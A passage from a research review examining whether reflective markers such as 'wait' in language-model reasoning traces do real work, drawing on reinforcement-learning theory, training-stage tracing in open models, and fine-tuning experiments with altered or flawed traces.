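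*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) offers the rival explanation that meaningless tokens help by shifting the model's activations, which wouldn't require the tokens to hold any intermediate results. Brauer and colleagues tested whether filler dots hold such results by copying the activations at the dots from one equation problem into another. The first problem's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th in the second run's ranking of possible next tokens, so the dots had carried information specific to the problem, though the model gave that answer in only 6 per cent of cases. They also found that the model's computation with the dots resembled an ordinary single pass spread over more positions, whereas when the model wrote its steps out, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it.

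An empty "let me double-check" might therefore help a little by giving the model more positions to compute in. Deleting the phrase removes its words and those positions, while replacing it with an equal number of dots removes only the words, so an experiment on function should ideally do both. Filler is no substitute for a full trace on problems that need serial work. When He and colleagues posed a version of the cups problem in words, Qwen3-32B solved 62 per cent of the four-move cases with its full trace, but none of the models they tested exceeded 3 per cent with filler.

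### What outcome reward does to idle text

The policy-gradient formula shows why outcome-based reward should have no consistent effect on markers that do nothing. Training tries to raise the expected reward J(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters and the reward R(y) is 1 if response y ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

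∇J(θ) = E[(R(y) − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Here π_θ is the probability the model assigns to each token yₜ, given the question x and the tokens so far, and b is a baseline such as the average reward on that question. Every token in a response becomes more likely if the response's reward is above b and less likely if it is below b.

Now take a single point in a trace where the model writes "wait" with probability p. Let Q₁ be its chance of ending with the correct answer if it does and Q₀ its chance if it doesn't. The expected reward is pQ₁ + (1 − p)Q₀. If p is a logistic function of an adjustable score z, then:

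dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(Q₁ − Q₀)

An idle "wait" does not change the chance of success, so Q₁ = Q₀ and the expected push is zero. If both are 0.7 and the baseline is also 0.7, successes push the word up by 0.3 in 70 per cent of cases and failures push it down by 0.7 in the other 30 per cent, so the two cancel. If the word led to a useful check and raised the chance of success to 0.75, the push would be positive. Levy and colleagues make the same point informally, arguing that when training optimises only the final answer, the trace can take any form that serves that answer.

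Several features of actual training disturb this balance.

When length is limited, idle text can use up the room needed for the answer. If empty checks cut off 2 per cent of otherwise sound traces this way, Q₁ falls from 0.70 to 0.686, and training starts to discourage the checks.

Training that penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point tends to preserve old habits. Under the formula given earlier for such training, if the starting model succeeds equally often with and without a marker, the optimal model uses the marker exactly as often as the starting model did. The penalty alone would therefore preserve a useless phrase learned by imitation.

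Shared parameters may matter more for overproduction, because a marker's usefulness on some problems could lead the model to overuse it on others. The calculation above assumes that training can adjust one point in one trace separately, but the same parameters produce "wait" everywhere. If checking helps on hard problems, rewarding it there can also make the model more likely to double-check that Paris is the capital of France, where the extra words carry no penalty.

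Spreading one reward over a whole response adds noise. In a batch of eight attempts, a "wait" that contributes nothing may appear in most of the successes, and that update will reinforce it along with the steps that earned the reward. A real run has too few samples for such accidents to cancel out completely, so the word can become more or less frequent by chance. Such markers have become more common in some actual runs and disappeared in others, and the formula alone doesn't predict which will happen.

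### How much deliberation there is to copy

The hypothesis also assumes that human text contains enough visible deliberation for a model to learn from, although published work rarely records failed attempts. Richardson and colleagues distinguish between producing the outputs of thought and carrying out its process. They call the difference the "process gap" and argue that more text of the same kind can't close it. If they are right, a model that frequently writes "wait" may have learned the habit from something other than ordinary human prose, such as the model-written traces that some developers add during mid-training.

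One reply is that people do record second thoughts in transcripts, forum threads and worked solutions. Such passages could be rare but still plentiful. If one in 100,000 of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens came from text of this kind, the data would include 59 million such tokens. That share is hypothetical, and the real one could be much higher or lower. Even these sources are selective, since a worked solution usually leaves out the approaches that failed.

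People rarely write down their deliberation, which makes the origin claim harder to defend but could make the claim about lack of function easier to defend. A paper may report that a result was "carefully checked" without showing any of the checking. If a model were trained mostly on text like this, its training data would contain the words that signal care far more often than the work they refer to.

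## Where words like "wait" enter a model's training

The first widely discussed account of where "wait" comes from credited reinforcement learning rather than human text. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero by applying outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Later researchers traced the word through the training of open models and found that models usually learn it before reinforcement learning, from their training data.

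### The "aha moment" and the first replies

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training while its traces grew steadily longer. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back to the start of the problem. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the right incentives alone can lead a model to develop its own strategies. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like after peer review, but it kept the episode in the published version.

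In their supplement, Guo and colleagues count ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and find that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But these are raw counts, and longer traces contain more of every word. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in arguments of any kind.

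In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition mathematics questions. The model wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction resembles informal human writing. R1-Zero reflected more often than this base model, but Liu and colleagues found that this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

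Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1-Zero, can make traces longer for reasons unrelated to reflection. GRPO samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Its usual form divides each answer's training signal by the answer's length. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 2,000, each token of the longer one receives half the penalty. Training therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are correct. When they removed this division and a second source of bias, wrong answers became substantially shorter. Some of the growth in R1-Zero's traces may have come from this bias.

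Kou and colleagues cite two further replies from 2025. Essential AI reported that models begin to correct themselves during pretraining. In a paper on "four habits" of models that improve their own reasoning, Gandhi and colleagues found that reflection was latent in the pretrained Qwen2.5 models. Both replies concern self-correction or reflection, which can occur without the word "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results in which the model learned elaborate self-correction but never adopted the "Wait, wait" tone.

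### Tracing the word through open models

Kou and colleagues wanted to know when in training models start using the word "wait". They gave models problems from MATH-500, a set of competition questions, and counted how often "wait" appeared, in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens of output. They tested 120 finished models, along with versions that developers had saved partway through training. They treated a rate below 0.05, or one "wait" in 20,000 tokens, as near absence. The table groups the models whose training route they could establish.

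| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base model that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, from a model that lacks the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Later training on a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Developers did not release the base model | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

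Across the 18 runs in the first row, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of them. One of the 17, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent accuracy and used the word 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the team's own runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math models, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait".

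The gains partly reflect the wording of the prompts. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent on five benchmarks when they gave it only the question, and 0.0 per cent when they wrapped the question in DeepSeek's template. Some of the 42.9 points may therefore come from models getting used to an unfamiliar format. But a model that answers 91.4 per cent of the questions correctly without writing "wait" doesn't need the word to answer them.

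The exception is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had already learned the habit, because its developers had added more reasoning and synthetic data late in pretraining. With the same reinforcement learning recipe, a larger Qwen3 model had a rate of only 0.04. Outcome reward can apparently make the word more common even when the base model almost never uses it, although 0.29 is less than a tenth of the typical rate after fine-tuning on traces.

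The contrast is clearest among four models built on Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, trained only with reinforcement learning, wrote "wait" less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens. A version fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1 wrote it 3.25 times. QwQ-32B, which had reinforcement learning after an initial stage on data its developers have not released, wrote it 4.42 times. The fine-tuned version and QwQ-32B answered about 90 per cent of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than Open-Reasoner-Zero. Models can also pick up other words from the traces they train on. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, fine-tuned on answers from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, mostly opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" and seldom writes "wait".

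Olmo 3's developers released versions from every stage of training, which makes it possible to see when "wait" became common. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining. After mid-training, which included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03, about a hundred times as high. It reached 4.94 by the end of base training. The immediate source of this model's frequent use of "wait" is therefore very probably reasoning traces rather than ordinary human text.

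This evidence shows at which stage of training the change happened but not which examples caused it, and mid-training also added mathematics, code and instructions. The pretraining versions solved almost none of the problems, so they had little working to check. But Qwen2.5-32B, also a base model, solved 35.8 per cent of them and still almost never wrote "wait". These low rates show only that the models rarely wrote the word when given a mathematics question, not that human text lacks second thoughts. Two other base models, MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, had reasoning data in their pretraining and already wrote "wait" more than four times per 1,000 tokens.

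Human annotators also judged 27 uses of "wait" from each of two stages of Olmo 3's training, without knowing which stage each use came from. They rated 2 of the pretraining uses as reflective, and 15 of the uses after mid-training. The change was therefore partly a change in meaning, though nearly half of the later uses were still not reflective.

### Where the trace-writing models got it

If models learn "wait" from other models' traces, the models that wrote those traces must have learned it somewhere too. Some of Olmo 3's mid-training traces came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, whose training data is not public. DeepSeek has disclosed more about its models.

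According to the supplement by Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages and e-books, with no deliberate use of model-written text. Some of the web pages contained many answers by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from those indirectly. But the training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Those answers would have come from ordinary chatbots, so human writing is the more likely source of the base model's occasional "wait". Reinforcement learning then made the word much more common in R1-Zero.

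People intervened again when DeepSeek turned R1-Zero into its public model, R1. The developers collected R1-Zero's successful traces and had annotators rewrite them in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 learned from thousands of these examples before its reinforcement learning began. The developers wanted R1 to think in the first person because users find this more engaging. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person.

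This is unusually direct evidence that developers have chosen a deliberative style for its effect on readers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the style may win unwarranted trust and state that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". They do not report whether the rewriting made "wait" more or less common. DeepSeek then spread R1's style further by training both the final R1 and a family of smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1.

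This evidence suggests that R1's use of "wait" comes indirectly from human writing. Web text supplied occasional uses, reinforcement learning made them more frequent, and annotators revised the traces for human readers. A model trained on R1's traces learns a use of the word shaped by all three.

### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited marker

Once a model writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word more common, leave its frequency unchanged or remove it. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero with reinforcement learning on mathematics straight after base training. Kou and colleagues found that the model's rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. Accuracy rose from about 52 to 85 per cent over the same run. In MiMo-7B, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the rate rose less, from 4.95 to 6.62.

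Olmo 3 also changed how it used the word. Sentences that began with "wait" shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and repeated forms like "Wait, wait" became more common. Kou and colleagues compare three correct solutions to one problem, from before, during and after reinforcement learning. "Wait" appeared 10, 16 and 36 times, although the last solution was only about a quarter longer than the first. Before reinforcement learning, the model used it to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" Afterwards, it also put the word before values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

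Some of these uses look unnecessary. The rate rose most on easy material, from 4.62 to 17.10 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 5.03 to 7.37 on AIME, a set of competition problems. A rate per token does not show how many of the extra uses were needless, but it is hard to see why easier problems would require more frequent second thoughts. The figures also depend on how the researchers sample the text. With less randomness, the final model's rate was 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, and 29 per cent of its responses reached the length limit.

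Rewarding correct answers does not always produce this increase. Kou and colleagues trained the same Olmo 3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rate fell to 0.81 times its original value, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step of the released run. They did not establish which difference between the recipes caused this. When Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on traces before reinforcement learning, the word's frequency hardly changed, rising from 3.9 to 4.5 in the smaller model and falling from 4.5 to 4.2 in the larger one.

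### A planted marker that disappeared

To test the effect of reward more directly, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which does not normally write "wait", on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would make it still more common, but after 400 steps the word did not appear once in about 3.1 million tokens. Accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent.

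"Wait" might have disappeared simply because the model's responses became shorter. Before reinforcement learning, 48.4 per cent of responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training strongly favoured shorter answers. The average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only responses that finished within it. The rate still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9 to 68.2 per cent. They conclude that training penalised the marker itself and not only long responses.

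In theory, outcome reward has no consistent effect on a marker that does nothing, so this one probably did some harm. Even under the longer limit, 23.3 per cent of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit, and in a separate check about a fifth of them got stuck in loops. A habit of starting sentences with "Wait," could make such loops more likely, though the experiment did not test this. When the researchers planted "Next," instead, under the original limit, reinforcement learning also reduced that word, to 12 per cent of its starting rate.

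The planted marker resembles the empty habit that the hypothesis describes. The researchers could replace "Wait," with "Next," or delete it and keep the rest of the trace, so the model had learned to open sentences this way more than to check them. In this case, rewarding correct answers removed the habit. Markers that survive such training may still be useless, since the recipe that made "wait" more common in Olmo 3 also increased uses that seem to serve no purpose.

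### Whether "wait" follows errors

A marker that a model copied from traces might still carry information about mistakes, which is what the planted-error test described earlier measures.

After reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 RL-Zero wrote "wait" in 73.7 per cent of the cases with an error and 25.4 per cent of those without. Kou and colleagues summarise such pairs of rates with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. The first measure, d′, is the sensitivity of the response to real errors. The second, c, is the criterion, which shows how readily the response occurs at all:

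d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and larger proportions give larger values. Here z(0.737) is about 0.63 and z(0.254) is about −0.66. Their difference, d′, is about 1.29, where 0 would mean the word was unrelated to errors. The criterion is half of 0.66 − 0.63, or about 0.01. A value near 0 means the model misses errors about as often as it raises false alarms.

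| Olmo 3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct working | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After the RL-Zero recipe | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The base model's d′ of 0.77 counts against the idea that it had copied only the style of careful reasoning. It had learned "wait" from its training data, with no outcome-based reinforcement learning of its own, and already wrote the word more than twice as often after an error as after a correct step. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the link between "wait" and errors. Kou and colleagues had predicted instead that "wait" would spread to correct steps without becoming any better at marking wrong ones.

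Even if "wait" is more likely after an error, most of its uses can still follow correct steps. Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's steps contain an error and that the rates from the test apply. In 1,000 steps, "wait" would follow about 37 of the 50 wrong steps and 241 of the 950 correct ones, so only about 13 per cent of its uses would follow a mistake. "Wait" could therefore be a real response to errors and still be needless most of the time. The test doesn't support the claim that "wait" is purely decorative or the claim that it is well targeted.

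The test covers only arithmetic errors and does not show whether the word "wait" helps, because the model might detect an error first and write "wait" as a by-product. To see whether the word itself prompts revision, Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps. According to an automated judge, the final model then revised in 20.8 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent after "Next,". But the judge agreed poorly with human annotators, and a second detection method failed its own accuracy check, so the researchers treat the result as inconclusive.

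### Counting the word and judging the behaviour

The evidence that words like "wait" usually come from training data is strong for the models Kou and colleagues examined, but all of it except the planting experiment is observational. Models that learned from traces also differ from the others in the rest of their training data and in their training recipes. Each released training history is a single run, and a second run of the same recipe might have turned out differently. The reinforcement learning runs used models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics in English. The run that started the debate used a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. "Wait" might have spread in that run from rare use in the base model, as it did to a lesser extent in General-Reasoner.

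Counting one word also misses reflection that a model expresses in other ways. Kou and colleagues found that the obvious alternative, asking another language model to label each sentence as a revision or not, can mislead. Ten annotators with doctoral-level training labelled 60 sentences from Olmo 3, some from before reinforcement learning and some from late in the run. Based on their labels, weighted for how the sentences were chosen, the estimated share of revisions was 1.3 per cent before and 15.9 per cent late. Because the sample was so small, the later share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 per cent.

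One automated judge, applied to the same sentences, showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent because it labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second judge showed a rise from 1.5 to 12.9 per cent, close to the human result. A researcher using only the first judge would have concluded that reinforcement learning made the model revise less, but the human readers found that it revised more.

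## Experiments that train models on reasoning style with the content altered

Models usually learn to write "wait" from other models' traces, but they may also learn how to solve problems from those traces. To separate the two effects, experimenters fine-tune a model on traces that keep the form of careful reasoning but have altered content. They then compare its accuracy with that of the original model and of a copy trained on sound traces. If the benefit comes from the form alone, the altered traces should improve accuracy almost as much as the sound ones.

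Some alterations to a reasoning trace leave a model more to learn from than others. Suppose a correct trace reads, "91 looks prime. Wait, 7 × 13 = 91, so it is not prime." An experimenter could keep all of this and change only the final answer to "prime". The experimenter could also replace the digits with random ones, put the second sentence before the first, or delete the word "wait". A model may still learn to reason well from traces with one of these changes but not from traces with another.

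### Copying the style with a weaker teacher

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, first looked for stylistic patterns in 16,710 successful traces from DeepSeek-R1. They found four stages, which they took from research on human problem solving: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and drawing the results together. They also counted "pivots", phrases that mark a move from one stage to another:

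- Realisation pivots, such as "wait" or "oh", signal a mistake or an oversight.
- Verification pivots, such as "let me check", introduce a test of a result.
- Exploration pivots, such as "what if", introduce another approach.
- Integration pivots, such as "now I see how", combine earlier ideas.

The average trace had 93.5 pivots, and 96.1 per cent of traces had at least three kinds of pivot. Most were integration pivots, which include ordinary words like "therefore". Only 1.4 per trace were verification pivots, so the style includes much more than reconsidering earlier steps.

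Lippmann and Yang then had GPT-4o, a model without special training in long reasoning, imitate this style. Their prompt described the stages and pivots and told the model to backtrack as much as possible. They kept 18,242 traces that reached the correct answer and matched them with as many from DeepSeek-R1. For a third dataset, they had a smaller model replace each correct final answer in GPT-4o's traces with a similar-looking wrong one. The table shows how three instruction-tuned models scored on MATH-500 after training.

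| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o's traces, wrong final answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o's traces, correct final answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

GPT-4o's imitations were nearly as useful as the original traces for the two smaller models. Traces with wrong final answers also helped, although the wrong answers reduced Llama's gain by more than half. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these traces added only 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points.

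The working before each wrong answer was still correct, which makes the wrong-answer result less surprising. Lippmann and Yang acknowledge this and do not claim that style alone improves reasoning. They did not train a model on long GPT-4o solutions without the pivots, so the gains may come mostly from the 18,242 worked solutions rather than from the pivot phrases.

### How much of the content can be wrong

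In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used traces in which the reasoning itself was wrong. They had Gemma-2-27B attempt each training problem 64 times and sorted the traces by whether the final answer was correct. They then fine-tuned smaller base models on correct-answer traces, wrong-answer traces or human-written solutions.

Gemma-2-2B reached 40 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, after training on wrong-answer traces, 38 per cent after correct-answer traces and 29 per cent after human solutions, with 594 training examples of each kind. Llama-3.1-8B reached 59, 58 and 39 per cent. Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Three models scored 16 to 21 per cent on it after wrong-answer traces and 34 to 38 per cent after correct-answer ones. All these figures are the best test scores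 from any point in training, so they are somewhat inflated.

The final answer was a poor guide to the reasoning before it. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's traces that ended in a wrong answer and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces that ended in a correct answer, four had flawed reasoning. In one of these, the model counted the same three options three times and reached the correct total of nine by luck.

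To test how much error in its training data a model can tolerate, the researchers asked Gemma-2-27B for completely flawed solutions. One solution, to a problem about how many lemons are needed for lemonade, multiplies a ratio by the square root of 24 for no reason. They then trained Gemma-2-2B on different mixtures of these and correct-answer traces. Before this training, the model scored 12 per cent on MATH-500. Afterwards, it scored 23 per cent when none of the traces were flawed, 18 per cent when a quarter were, 14 per cent when half were, and 8 per cent when all were.

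Training on orderly-looking but nonsensical traces was therefore worse than no training. At the start of training, the model predicted these traces better than the human solutions, so they were not hard for it to imitate. The worse performance is strong evidence that the form of reasoning is not enough, although the traces may also have done harm by teaching the model to invent formulas.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that training on reasoning traces still improved a model's mathematics scores when most of the digits in the traces were random, but not when all of them were. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from an early version of QwQ-32B, which raised its average on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2 to 66.3 per cent. The model averaged 62.0 per cent when they replaced 70 per cent of the digits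 in the traces with random ones, and 2.7 per cent when they replaced every digit.

Simple arithmetic may explain the sudden collapse. If 70 per cent of digits are redrawn at random from 0 to 9, the original digit still appears 37 per cent of the time, and each of the other nine appears only 7 per cent of the time. A model trained to predict the next token can still learn that the right digit is the most likely. When every digit is redrawn, all ten are equally likely, so the model can't learn which is right. Its tolerance of noise therefore does not show that it ignored the content.

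### Markers and the order of steps

Li and colleagues also used a language model to find and remove markers such as "wait" and "let me think again" from the traces. Training on the stripped traces gave an average score of 63.0 per cent, compared with 66.3 per cent for the intact ones. This small difference may be noise, because removing only a fifth of the markers gave an even lower score, 62.3 per cent, and a single question on AIME, one of the four benchmarks, is worth 3.3 points.

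Changing the order of the steps lowered the average score far more. With every trace fully shuffled, it fell to 56.1 per cent, barely above the 54.2 per cent the model scored before training. Deleting all the steps and leaving only the written-up solution gave 49.5 per cent, and inserting the most stray steps gave 44.5 per cent.

Deleting two-thirds of the steps from the training traces produced a model that came very close to imitating the style of careful reasoning without its function. It used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score, 53.5 per cent, was no better. However, the experimenters got this result only by damaging the traces, and the same model improved by 12 points when trained on intact ones.

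Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content does not, but their "structure" includes much of what most people would call content. A correction makes sense only after the mistake it corrects, so shuffling the steps destroys the reasoning as well as its layout. The experiment does show that the words announcing a correction matter much less than a sensible sequence of steps. It doesn't show whether models trained without those words became worse at catching their own errors, because average accuracy also includes problems they would have solved at the first attempt.

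In *Aha-Flow Distillation*, Wang and Peng (2026) did the reverse, changing the markers and keeping the content. They had a language model rewrite "Wait, actually the formula is…" as "I'm correcting myself: the formula is…" and told it to preserve every calculation, dead end and check. They used the rewritten traces in self-distillation, where one copy of a model sees reference material and guides another copy that doesn't.

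Qwen3-8B averaged 59.2 per cent on two sets of competition problems with the original traces as reference material, and 59.5 per cent when rewritten traces replaced half of the originals. Wang and Peng's full method pairs rewritten traces with an instruction to reason confidently, and uses short solutions for the remaining examples. It reached 61.3 per cent, compared with 60.8 per cent for short solutions alone. Wang and Peng did not test the rewritten traces alone. Still, such small differences are consistent with the finding that a model can learn from a correction whether or not the correction begins with "wait".

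### Mazes, where a program can check the trace

It is hard to measure exactly how wrong a reasoning trace is when it is written in ordinary prose. A group led by Subbarao Kambhampati avoids this problem by training models to find paths through mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Their reference method was A\* search, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left.

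Each A\* trace records when a square joins the list, when the algorithm finishes with it, and its two distances. A program can therefore check every line of a trace that a model writes. The researchers generated 50,000 training problems and compared models trained on correct traces with models trained only on mazes and their solutions. They also trained models on corrupted traces.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude from these studies that a consistent pattern for the model to fit may be enough to improve accuracy, regardless of what the trace means. They add that even models trained only on correct traces sometimes write invalid ones, and they see little reason to expect outcome-based reinforcement learning to change this.

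A consistent pattern could also explain some of the language-model results. Inserting random digits or shuffling steps destroys patterns, whereas swapping the final answer leaves nearly all of them intact. But Gemma's flawed solutions were consistent enough for the smaller model to imitate easily, and they still lowered its score. Maze models also differ greatly from chatbots. Their traces contain no second thoughts such as "wait", so the maze experiments can test whether a trace has to be correct but not whether such words have any effect.

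Mazes also provide an exact measure of difficulty, the number of steps A\* needs. Vardhan Palod and others in the group used it to test whether models write longer traces for harder problems. According to the summary by Kambhampati and colleagues, a trivial "no-maze" problem shows that trace length does not always match difficulty. A long trace is therefore not evidence that the problem needed long thought.

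### Copied length without copied adjustment

In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of problems by how long people took to answer, because for most problems nobody knows how many steps a solver needs. They compared these times with the length of models' reasoning on six sets of problems, covering arithmetic, logic, relations between things and everyday judgements about causes.

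The 14 models included DeepSeek-R1 and six students fine-tuned on its traces. For comparison, they also included DeepSeek-V3 and an instruction-tuned counterpart for each student. The researchers correlated the logarithm of reasoning length with the logarithm of human time.

| Models | Correlation with human time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
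| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six students of DeepSeek-R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students had learned to write about as much as their teacher overall, but not to write more on the problems where it wrote more. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the sets, the correlation between the students' response lengths and DeepSeek-R1's was only 0.32. It was 0.39 for the instruction-tuned models, which had never imitated DeepSeek-R1, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is the clearest sign so far that a model can copy the length of careful reasoning without learning when to reason at length.

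Hu and colleagues describe the change as a nearly fixed multiplier of about 2.44, which the students apply regardless of difficulty. That figure is the slope of a regression on average tokens divided by accuracy, not on the length of individual answers. Multiplying every answer's length by 2.44 would add the same constant, about 0.89, to each logarithm and leave the correlation with human time unchanged. The students' correlation is well below that of the comparison models, so the multiplier must vary between problems in a way that does not follow human difficulty.

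The students were about four points more accurate than the instruction-tuned models, so their longer traces may have been useful on balance, even if many of the extra tokens were in the wrong places. How long people take is also an imperfect guide to what a model needs, since a small model may struggle with something people find easy. The study is much better evidence that the students overproduce reasoning than that the style has no function.

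Hu and colleagues attribute the poor adjustment to learning by imitation instead of reinforcement. Their study can't establish this because it used only one teacher model, which was far larger than most of its students.

Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025) offer some support in *Cognitive Flow*, which compares models of equal size. They had a language model label each step of a reasoning trace, for example as calculation or verification, and measured how often each kind of step followed another. They then compared these patterns with DeepSeek-R1's on 748 mathematics questions, scoring a perfect match as 1.

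On high-school questions, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.94 and 0.96. On elementary questions, they scored between 0.80 and 0.83, while QwQ-32B, which was not distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.96. QwQ-32B and the 32-billion-parameter distilled model ran in the same compressed form, so neither size nor compression explains the gap between them. However, QwQ-32B isn't a pure case of reinforcement learning, because its first stage of training is undisclosed.

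The students' traces on elementary questions also contained about 20 per cent less verification than those of their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. If the students simply added double-checks everywhere, they should have checked at least as much as the teacher on easy material. Models that adjust their checking poorly can evidently check too little as well as too much.

### Reasoning in another model's style

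A reasoning style that works for one model may not suit another. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, fine-tuned base models on ten worked solutions from various teacher models. Despite its high scores, DeepSeek-R1 was a consistently poor teacher in this setting, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct often did better. Yang and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to learn from ten long, wordy traces and can imitate concise solutions more easily.

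Chandra and colleagues tested whether familiar wording helps by having Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing their substance. Gemma-2-2B's best score on MATH-500 rose from 17 to 20 per cent, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30 to 37 per cent. The paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the base model than the originals, so some other change in the wording may have helped.

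Training on an unfamiliar style can make a model worse at problems it could already solve. In 2026, researchers trained several models on other models' answers to ordinary chat questions. The trained models largely kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and on following instructions, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning. Training Qwen models on stronger models' answers also harmed them, so imitation of weaker models does not fully explain the decline.

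The damage was shallow. A little training on the model's own earlier answers to chat questions unrelated to the tests usually restored most of its performance. Starting its response with a few words from the original model also helped. Training on lists of numbers from another model, which carry no reasoning style, did much less harm. A change of voice did not matter by itself either, since models trained on their own answers in the style of a pirate lost little or nothing in mathematics.

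These results suggest that reasoning style has a function, because changing it can stop a model from using an ability it already has. Style here includes how a model breaks up a problem, sets out its working and checks results, and a model could depend on all of these without needing the word "wait".

### Useful scaffolding or an existing ability

There are two explanations for why models improve after training on faulty traces. Writing in the style of careful reasoning may give the model intermediate results to build on, even if the examples it learned from were wrong. Or the training may only draw out an ability the base model already had. Both can be true, since a model may already be able to reason in writing but rarely do so unless prompted or trained to.

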